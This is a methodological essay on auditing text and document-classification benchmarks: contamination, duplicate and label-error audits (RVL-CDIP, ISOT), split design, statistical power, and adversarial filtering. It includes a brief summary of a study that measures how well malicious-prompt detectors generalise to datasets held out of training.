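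Without the training data, a benchmark builder has to infer exposure to a test text from the model's behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to the exact wording. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*) tested such methods on pairs of language models trained alike, except that one had test items inserted in its training data. The detectors' AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, for items inserted once, and at least 0.96 for items inserted 64 or 256 times. A negative result from these methods therefore doesn't rule out light exposure.

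*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to test material during training can change a model's score. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and a right answer that depended on an arbitrary private fact. Two copies of each model were trained, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and then compared on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25%, and most of the gain usually remained after rewording. The gain varied so much between models and types of task that no standard deduction would correct a contaminated score.

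Dropping the suspect questions may not correct the score either. Suppose 30% of the questions are hard ones that the model has seen in training. It gets 95% of these right but would have got 40% without exposure, and it gets 80% of the other questions right. Its score is 84.5%, and dropping the contaminated questions lowers that to 80%, but its score without exposure would have been 68%. Wei and colleagues propose that developers plant some test items in the training data at known rates, so that they can calibrate a detector with as few as ten examples and estimate what the model would have scored without exposure. A benchmark builder can't do this for someone else's model. The builder's best protection is to collect test texts written after the model's training data ends and keep some of them private.

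### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for recognising types of document. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from the archives of tobacco litigation, spread evenly over 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. The best published accuracy is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports an audit of the whole collection.

To find duplicates, they compared each test page with its ten most similar training pages, and accepted a pair only if both the images and the recognised text matched closely enough. They tuned this rule on 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand. It accepted no false pairs but missed 17% of the true ones, so their duplicate counts are probably too low. They counted filled-in copies of the same form as duplicates, because layout is most of what identifies a document's type.

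By this measure, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate in training, ranging from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. The share in the validation set was almost the same, at 35.4%. The duplicates are spread throughout the collection, so drawing a new random split would not remove them.

Larson and Leach then scored models on only the test pages without a duplicate. Some of the models had never trained on RVL-CDIP, so their scores show whether the remaining pages are harder.

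| Model | Accuracy on all test pages | Accuracy on pages without a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies with a linear classifier | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| AlexNet (page image) | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| SigLIP (page image, not trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2% | 57.6% |

Models trained on RVL-CDIP lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. Most models not trained on it changed little, which suggests that the loss came from the missing duplicates. However, part of the loss came from label errors, which are more common on the remaining pages. With labels corrected in both training and testing, the loss was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

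Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages and found problems with 10.5% of the labels: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos, but 1.5% for résumés. RVL-CDIP came without written category definitions, so these rates depend on the definitions that Larson and Leach wrote.

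Models had learned the benchmark's labeling errors. On 1,166 test pages that the reviewers moved to another category, LayoutLMv3 gave the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. A model can reach 98.8% on this benchmark only by reproducing most of the faulty labels. Confident learning, an automatic method for finding label errors, found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels because it relied on models that had learned the errors.

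### Choosing a split

| Split | How to make it | What both portions may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the texts | Sources, topics, periods and copies |
| Time-based | Train on earlier texts and test on later ones | Publishers and their house styles |
| Topic-disjoint | Give each topic to one portion | Publishers that cover several topics |
| Source-disjoint | Give each publisher or author to one portion | The builder's collection method and labelling rules |
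| Leave one dataset out | Train on all datasets except one and test on that one | Whatever the datasets have in common |

The choice of split depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use. A split by date suits a filter for next year's messages from the same users, but it does little to expose a house style that stays the same from year to year. On ISOT, Verma's classifier lost almost nothing with a split by date but lost five points of average precision with a split by topic. The last of the five splits is the strictest, because the held-out dataset can differ in source, format and labelling rules at once.

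### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this last test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules. He combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He then ran each prompt through a language model and trained a logistic regression to classify the prompts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

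In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin divided the combined prompts into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. He also tested on whole datasets left out of training. For this, he merged two similar datasets, trained on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until each had served as the test set. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop was 0.080 to 0.165.

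The drop in accuracy varied between datasets. For each dataset, the table shows accuracy on its test portion when training included other prompts from that dataset, and accuracy when the whole dataset was held out of training. The two columns use somewhat different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
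| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label the prompts in those 11 datasets correctly just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified the source dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. One-label datasets can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes.

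Some of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, and mixing scores on different scales can lower the pooled AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Pooling can't explain the falls in accuracy on single datasets, although a badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy too.

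To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. He compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets).

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the top 50 features for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B were shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it ranges from 14% at a threshold of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

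Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, also failed to close the gap.

Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if the remaining datasets resemble it. Accuracy on two sets of openly harmful requests averaged 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when he held out the whole category. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves those copies in the training data, so a builder should remove duplicates across datasets first.

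### Reading a drop on new data

A lower score on another dataset doesn't by itself show that the model relied on a shortcut. The new texts may be harder, or the class shares may differ, which changes precision even if the model is just as good. Each of these explanations can be tested separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A lost shortcut | Remove or reverse the suspected cue in the original test texts | The score falls there too, while people's accuracy does not |
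| A different class mix | Resample the new texts to the original class shares | Most of the drop disappears |
| A different labelling rule | Have people relabel a sample of the new texts under the original guidelines | The model agrees much better with the relabelled sample |
| A harder type of text | Score people, or a model that has trained on neither dataset, on both | Their scores fall as well |

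The class mix is the easiest to check because it needs no new labels or training. A model may also rank the new texts well but use the wrong cut-off. Choosing a new cut-off on a small labelled sample and scoring the model on the rest will show whether this is the problem.

These causes can combine, as they do in RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents of the same types, mostly unconnected with tobacco. LayoutLMv3 was 94.8% accurate on the original test pages and 83.7% on the new ones. SigLIP, which had not trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 56.2% on the original pages and 92.3% on the new ones, so the new documents were not harder in themselves.

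When Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on corrected labels, it scored 97.5% on the corrected test pages and 97.2% on the new documents. Nearly all the improvement on the new documents came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the old labels had recognised 16% to 31% of these pages, depending on the training run, and the retrained models recognised 93%. For LayoutLMv3, faulty training labels explain most of the drop in its accuracy on the new documents. The models that used only page images improved too, but they still depended on the look of old scans and were 9 to 20 points less accurate on the new documents than on the test pages.

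## Deciding which uses the benchmark is fit for

A dataset that fails some of these checks can still be useful. RVL-CDIP has duplicated pages and faulty labels, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to how accurately a model will sort new documents. But LayoutLMv3, trained on those labels, sorted 83.7% of the newer documents correctly, so the dataset was useful for training.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow from educational testing the rule that validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score, not to the test itself. They advise researchers to state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it follows from the score, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their main example is ImageNet. When researchers collected a new test set in the same way, models scored about 11% to 14% worse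 on it, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore decent evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong on other images.

Most text benchmarks have one or more of four uses.

| Use | What has to be true | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Better models score higher, by more than chance variation | Paired tests, and rankings before and after correcting labels |
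| Supplying training data | Models learn something that works elsewhere | Scores on separately labelled texts from other sources |
| Estimating performance in one setting | The test texts resemble the texts in that setting | A random sample from the setting, or a split that holds out whatever will be new there |
| Supporting a claim about an ability | Choosing the right labels takes that ability | Partial-input baselines, edited texts and comparison with other tests |

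A benchmark whose faults make its absolute scores unreliable can still rank models correctly, but only if the faults affect all the models about equally. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image. Some of the models with the best F1 scores on the old labels fell to the bottom of the ranking on the new ones.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found items with no stable best answer, such as a choice between two replies of nearly equal quality. These items may still be usable for training, where errors average out over many examples, but they are unsuitable for a benchmark, where scoring assumes each label is correct.

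### Claims about an ability

Abilities such as reasoning or reading comprehension are constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes constructs as theoretical quantities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about a construct.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark builders deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

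| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84.0% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 68.8% |
| No comparison with people's scores | 67.6% |
| No comparison with similar benchmarks | 64.8% |
| No evidence offered for construct validity | 46.6% |
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |

Of the benchmarks that defined their subject, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.524 over 46 papers). However, the lack of statistical testing is too common to be a coding error.

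Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Of these, error analysis adds the most to the checks already described. If models fail mostly because they misread the required answer format, the benchmark is partly a test of formatting. Bean and colleagues also suggest testing such side skills separately.

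They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less satisfied with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two skills.

We can test a claim about what a benchmark measures by comparing its scores with those from other benchmarks. If a new benchmark measures reasoning, its ranking of models should be closer to those of other reasoning benchmarks (convergent validity) than to those of benchmarks for other constructs (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to make such comparisons. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, which tests for social bias. A question might say only that Maria and John go to the gym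 together, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Someone who picks the model with the highest BBQ accuracy may therefore be picking the best reasoner rather than the least biased model. The builder of a new benchmark can repeat this test by running only a subset of the 53 models, because Desai and colleagues have released all their scores.

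Comparing model rankings on a new benchmark with rankings on existing ones has two weaknesses. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so rankings correlate about as strongly between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each type. The scoring method also affects rankings, and benchmarks that use a language model as judge gave similar rankings whatever their subject. A builder should therefore compare the new benchmark with others that use a different format.

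### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between current scores and the highest score a model could deservedly reach. Ranking models becomes difficult when little of it is left. Suppose model A gets 97% of 1,000 items right and model B gets 98%. If two separate sets of 1,000 items had produced these scores, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000 + 0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000) = 0.70 points.

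The one-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But both models answered the same items, and that calculation ignores how their errors overlap. McNemar's test uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is wrong on b items and B alone is wrong on c,

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

A has 30 errors and B has 20, so the result depends on how many they share.

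| Errors in common | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | z | Chance of a split this uneven between equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2% |

The same two accuracy scores can be weak or strong evidence that one model is better than another, depending on which items each model got right, so a benchmark should publish each model's answer to every item. Even paired tests, which compare models item by item, can fail to distinguish the top models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, in which paired tests found no significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the top thirty.

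More items make it easier to tell two models apart, but it takes many more when both are near the ceiling. If two models disagree on a share d of the items and their accuracies differ by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 7.85 × d ÷ δ² items. Telling 80% from 81% takes about 7,850 items if the models disagree on 10% of them. Telling 98% from 98.1%, which is the same 5% cut in errors, takes about 78,500 if they disagree on 1%. This tenfold increase is more realistic than the hundredfold increase that Bowman and Dahl (2021) give in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, because theirs would require the more accurate models to disagree as often as the weaker ones. Even a tenfold increase is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

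More items don't help if the labels are wrong. If 30 of the 1,000 labels in the example are wrong, model A could score 97% with every answer correct. Model B can reach 98% only by matching at least ten of the wrong labels. If A is perfect, a significant paired test would reliably show that B reproduces the dataset's errors better.

### When weak and strong models both score near 100%

If a word-frequency classifier and a leading language model both score 99%, the task may be easy, or the dataset may contain a shortcut that both models found. Some legitimate tasks are easy. Telling Finnish emails from English ones, for example, takes little more than a list of common words. The simple model's high score fits both explanations, but three of the earlier checks can separate them. If the task is easy, the features that best predict the label follow from what the label means, the score stays high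 on texts from sources not used in training, and predictions stay the same when a suspected cue is edited out.

An easy, valid benchmark can't rank strong models, but it can catch a model that fails at something basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately easy benchmark of 544 prompts in families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get everything in a family right. Much of that drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time on four independent attempts gets all four right 88.5% of the time. The lower figure still matters to anyone who needs a model to complete four simple steps without an error.

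### Filtering out the items that models solve

Removing the items that models get right creates new headroom. An influential method for this is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a large set of pronoun puzzles. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
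3. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists, and have each one label the items left out of its subset.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of those classifiers that labelled it correctly.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, and repeat until few predictable items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The best argument for this method is that it can remove cues nobody thought to look for. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced model accuracy on SNLI from 92% to 62%, while people's performance remained high. They also trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that remained after filtering and tested it on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer. It scored 94%, 46% and 39% on the three types of pair, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI.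 On most other outside tests, the difference was within three points. Training on the smaller, filtered set therefore made the model somewhat more accurate where one known shortcut fails.

Bowman and Dahl object to using the method for test sets. They want a benchmark to have valid content, reliable labels, enough statistical power and some way of exposing harmful social biases, and they argue that items a particular model fails may provide none of these. Filtering can remove all the items that test a skill the task requires, because the filtering model already has that skill. It also favors models that differ from the filtering model, since a new model can top the ranking if its mistakes fall on items the filter removed.

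Later work supports much of this objection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* applied AFLite with 18 different filtering models. Most models scored 80% to 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest filtering model. With scores so close together, a few items can change the ranking, which also depended heavily on which model did the filtering. Models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model they were built on, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom.

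Using a panel of models reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. If four of the other seven models solve a question, it is dropped when the eighth also solves it and kept when the eighth fails. A model's own answers can therefore only lower its score on the remaining questions, provided that the same answers are used for filtering and scoring. Li simulated such panels with archived MMLU answers and found that membership lowered a model's score by 6.5 points in a panel of eight and 1.0 in a panel of 64.

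Filtering changed the rankings less than the scores. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than would change with a random selection of questions. The established reversals all hurt descendants of two Llama-2 models, whose family made up four of the eight models used for filtering. Filtering with a varied panel of models can therefore produce a reasonable ranking of models unrelated to the panel.

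Label errors are a worse problem, since models usually "fail" an item whose label is wrong.

Error rate among kept items = original error rate × (share of mislabelled items kept ÷ share of all items kept).

If 3% of 10,000 labels are wrong and a filter for items that models fail keeps 600, including 240 of the 300 mislabelled ones, 40% of the new benchmark is mislabelled. In Guo's ImageNet study, only 11% of the images that every classifier failed were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name, which is what such a filter should find. Human review can help but doesn't guarantee correct labels. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures from those that passed the filter, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, roughly the same rate as in ImageNet. For ImageNet-Hard, people removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images taken from ImageNet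 still have no correct label.

### What to do when a dataset fails a check

**Repair** suits faults that someone can find and fix item by item, such as duplicates and wrong labels. *HLE-Verified* (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and sorted defects by whether they were in the question, the answer or the worked solution. A question with a missing condition needs rewriting, while a wrong final answer may need only a new label.

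A repaired benchmark needs a new version number, a list of the changes and new scores for the older models. The change in scores can also help show whether a model had memorised the published labels. When Philippov and colleagues corrected 211 word-sense labels, GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 of those items and from right to wrong on five, whereas a model that had memorised the labels should have lost points. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because the items came from those where a panel of models had already disagreed with the published label.

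**Restricting the stated use** takes the least work, and is often the right option when the problem is how the builder collected the texts. A dataset of reviews from one website can support the claim that model A classifies that site's reviews better than model B does, but not an accuracy figure for other sites. The restriction belongs beside the score, since people will copy the number without reading the rest of the paper.

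**A harder subset** is useful when a benchmark is sound but models already score near its maximum. The builder should publish it alongside the full set, because filtering distorts the mix of texts and makes the subset useless for estimating performance in any real setting. People should check every item that survives the filter. Li recommends naming the models on the filtering panel and their families, stating the filtering rule and how it treats ties, and reporting scores separately for the panel models and other models in their families.

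**Withdrawal** is right when a benchmark has no worthwhile use, even a restricted one. If every positive text comes from one source and every negative text from another, no split or relabelling will separate the label from the source, and only new texts can fix the problem. Sometimes a benchmark is replaced by a better version. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, has moved Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro to a list of legacy evaluations and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, in its main index. The builder of a withdrawn dataset should leave the files available with a notice explaining the fault, so that others can recheck papers that relied on the dataset.

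## A full audit of one fake news dataset

The ISOT fake news dataset looks sound by the usual standards. It has 44,898 articles, 52.3% of them labelled fake, and classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. In September 2026, Verma published an audit that applied most of the checks from the earlier sections to this dataset.

The ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria built the dataset. All 21,417 real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, although the lab describes the dataset's texts as coming from "different legitimate news sites" and from sites that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. Each article has a title, a body, a subject and a date, but the files do not name the publishers of the fake articles.

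Verma joined each title to its body, removed the agency's name, and dropped duplicates and very short texts. That left 38,826 articles, 46.1% of them fake, so the majority-class baseline is 53.9%. About nine in ten of the discarded articles were fake. He then trained four linear classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The best had an F1 of 0.9905 on 7,766 test articles, with fake as the positive class. It labeled 24 real articles as fake and missed 44 fake ones.

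The choice of classifier hardly mattered. A paired test showed no significant difference between the top two, and naive Bayes scored 0.9558 even though it wrongly assumes that words occur independently.

### Subjects, agency tags and copies

The subject field is enough to determine the label. Every real article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every fake one has one of six others, such as "News" or "left-news". A classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. A blog post, *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000*, reports the same result from the subject and date fields. The score of any model that had the subject among its inputs therefore cannot show whether it learned anything from the articles. *FakeSwarm* (2023) lists the subjects of both classes, which do not overlap, but concludes that subjects do not help to tell the classes apart.

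The agency's name is nearly as revealing. It appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a program that looks only for the name would be about 99.6% accurate on the raw data. Verma's best classifier was less accurate than that on the cleaned data.

The third leak is copying, which affects 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) in a random split of the raw data. The blog post found only 211 exact duplicates in the same files, probably because it compared whole rows, which differ when the same article appears under two subjects.

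To see how much the leaks mattered, Verma trained a logistic regression on different versions of the data.

| What the classifier saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

The fall from 0.9935 to 0.9814 is the effect of removing two leaks, not all three as Verma writes, because the 0.9935 was measured with the subject field already removed. He also overstates the effect of duplicates when he writes that roughly a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text. A fifth of the test articles were copies, but removing duplicates lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so the classifier would have labelled nearly all of the copies correctly without having memorised them.

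*FakeSwarm* removed the agency tags and reports that this made the dataset "as objective and unbiased as possible". By Verma's figures, removing the tags lowers F1 by only half a point, so whatever makes the dataset easy is still there without them.

### The signal that survives cleaning

Verma looked for that signal in three ways, again with logistic regression. He first varied the vocabulary size. F1 was 0.9835 with only 5,000 words and word pairs, slightly higher than the 0.9800 with all 175,406.

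He then reduced the training data. With 135 articles, F1 was 0.680, little better than the 0.631 from labeling every article fake. It rose to 0.870 with 271 articles and 0.933 with 543, or 2% of the training portion.

Lastly, he deleted the words that most influenced the classifier. F1 fell to 0.960 without the top 100 and to 0.926 without the top 1,000. The final score was roughly four times as far from perfect as the original, so those words mattered, but thousands of weaker cues could largely replace them.

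An easy but legitimate task could give the same three results, so the words that best predict each label are better evidence of a shortcut. The strongest predictors of a real article include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agency writing. The strongest predictors of a fake one include "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from picture credits and embedded media on web pages. None of these words has anything to do with whether a story is true.

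Such differences are hard to see by eye. *Interpretable Fake News Detection with Topic and Deep Variational Models* (2022) compared word clouds of short ISOT texts and judged that word frequencies alone would not separate the classes well. But Verma's word-frequency classifier reached an F1 of 0.9265 using only the titles. The 2022 paper also notes that the dataset's makers left punctuation and grammar mistakes in the fake articles, which gives a model that reads punctuation another cue.

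When Verma ran his code on shuffled labels, it scored no better than chance, which shows that the high scores come from the data and not from a fault in the code.

### Later dates and unfamiliar topics

Next, Verma changed what the test portion contained. For the time-based split, he trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. For the topic split, he trained on Reuters politics stories and three of the fake news subjects, then tested on Reuters world news and the other three. He tested two models on both splits: the best linear classifier and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which he fine-tuned on the same articles.

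Only 11% to 12% of the articles in the two new test portions were fake, and F1 depends on that share. Verma therefore also calculated F1 after discarding real articles at random until 46.1% of the articles were fake again. The table gives these figures as "matched".

| Test articles | Linear, F1 | Linear, matched F1 | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, matched F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
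| Later dates | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9922 | 0.9985 |
| Unfamiliar topics | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.2592 | 0.6886 |

The time-based split shows almost nothing once the class shares match, because house style barely changed between 2016 and 2017. Zhou and colleagues advise splitting news datasets by publisher as well as by time, but ISOT can't be split by publisher because all its real articles come from one.

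On unfamiliar topics, matching the class shares recovers most of the linear classifier's lost F1, so Verma attributes most of the fall to the change in shares and a badly placed cut-off. But the change in shares alone would have had little effect. On the random split, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of real articles. If it had kept its original error rates when only 11.9% of articles were fake, its F1 would have been about 0.973, a loss of less than two points. On the new topics, it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles. That lowers F1 by five points when the classes are nearly even and by 18 when fake articles are rare, so neither the change in shares nor the higher rate of false flags accounts for much of the fall without the other.

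A better cut-off would have raised the score from 0.8067 to 0.8887, but finding that cut-off requires labelled articles on the new topics, which users of the classifier would not normally have.

Verma also cites the fall in average precision, from 0.9995 to 0.9475, as evidence of a real loss, but wrongly says that the change in class shares doesn't affect this measure. The matched F1 is safer evidence, and AUC also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9872.

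DistilBERT did far worse. It caught 99.9% of the fake articles on the new topics but also flagged about 77% of the real ones, so only 15% of its flags were right. It still ranked the articles fairly well (AUC 0.965), and the best possible cut-off would have given an F1 of 0.80. Its validation score, which a builder would use to decide whether the model was ready, was 0.9995. Verma had to take the validation articles from the training topics, since a builder has no labels for future topics, so the score could not have revealed the failure. When he repeated the experiment with five random seeds, F1 averaged 0.26 on the new topics and 0.9999 on the validation articles.

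Anyone choosing between the two models on a random split would have picked DistilBERT, which does worse on new topics. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, found a similar pattern in models trained on titles or single statements from five datasets, including ISOT. Transformers did best on the dataset they were trained on, with up to 99.9% accuracy on ISOT titles, but mostly had F1 scores near 50% on the other datasets. The scores of simpler models usually dropped less.

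Verma acknowledges that the subject labels used for the topic split also reflect where and when the articles were collected, so he can't say that topic alone caused the drop. The split is also lenient in one respect, because all the real articles still came from Reuters. A model that had learned Reuters style in general should have recognised them. DistilBERT seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps the style of Reuters stories about US politics.

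### The test on LIAR

For his last test, Verma trained the models on all 38,826 ISOT articles and ran them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated for truth. He counted the three lowest of its six ratings as fake and the three highest as real, which made 43.6% of the 1,267 test statements fake.

The AUCs were 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. With this many statements the standard error is about 0.016, so the models ranked the statements slightly better than chance. None was useful, because always answering "real" is 56.4% accurate and the three models were between 51% and 54% accurate, judging by their published recalls.

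This test is probably the weakest part of the audit, though Verma calls it decisive. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so the test changes the length and type of text as well as the source. He checked that every LIAR statement contained at least one term from the ISOT vocabulary, which rules out little more than empty inputs.

LIAR is also hard for models trained on it. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) found that simple text classifiers trained on LIAR were 51% to 60% accurate. Iceland cites 62% accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa, with the ratings divided the same way as in Verma's work. Even a transformer trained on LIAR beats the majority-class baseline by only about six points, so a model trained on ISOT had little chance to show on LIAR that it had learned anything about truth.

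A better test would use full articles from another collection. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, tried this with a multilingual transformer that scored 1.000 on held-out ISOT articles. It was 50.1% accurate on 63,121 articles from WELFake, but the published scores contradict each other, so the experiment needs to be repeated. Haroon also reports a macro-F1 of 0.251 for the same test, and with two classes macro-F1 can't be below 0.33 when accuracy is 50%. If the F1 is correct, the model was wrong on at least about two thirds of the articles. That would suggest that the two datasets' label codes were swapped, in which case the model may have transferred rather well. WELFake also takes some of its articles from Reuters, which a model trained on ISOT ought to recognise.

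*Transforming Fake News* (2021) provides similar, older evidence. It describes an earlier neural network that was trained on ISOT and generalised poorly to another news dataset.

### Why training on ISOT cannot force a model to learn truth

Suppose that every Reuters article in ISOT is true and every article from the flagged sites is false. One rule calls an article real if it reads like Reuters copy, and another calls it real if its claims are true. Both rules give the same label to every article in this dataset, so they have the same training error and the same test score. Training adjusts a model only to reduce its errors, and the two rules make the same errors.

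In practice a model learns whichever rule is easier. House style is visible in the text, but checking a claim usually takes outside evidence that these models don't have. More articles from the same sources would not help, because the two rules would agree on those too. A larger model doesn't help either. DistilBERT could represent far more of an article's meaning than a list of word frequencies can, but it did worse on new topics.

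A model trained on ISOT could still take truth into account if pretraining gave it some information about which claims are plausible. But no ISOT score could show that it did, and nothing in the training rewards it for doing so.

The two rules can be distinguished only on texts where style and truth disagree and the labels follow the truth, such as a false story from a reliable agency or an accurate one from a flagged site. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, or pairs of true and false stories matched by outlet and topic. Deleting more words from ISOT would not create such cases. Its builder should withdraw it as a test of fake news detection, though a score on it still fairly measures how well a model can tell Reuters from a particular set of websites.

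### Labels inherited from publishers

The audit used the existing labels without checking whether each article from a flagged site was false. *Yesterday's News* (2024) describes publisher labels as a cheap proxy and warns that an individual article may not match its publisher's label.

Other collections suggest that the difference can be large. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) used models to match medical articles with fact-checked claims and to judge whether each article supported the claim. Among matches from unreliable sources, the models put the article on the false side in 22% of cases and on the true side in 17%, and the rest were unknown. For reliable sources, the figures were 17% and 20%. The models' mistakes probably make the two groups look more alike than they are, but a source's reputation was a poor guide to any one article.

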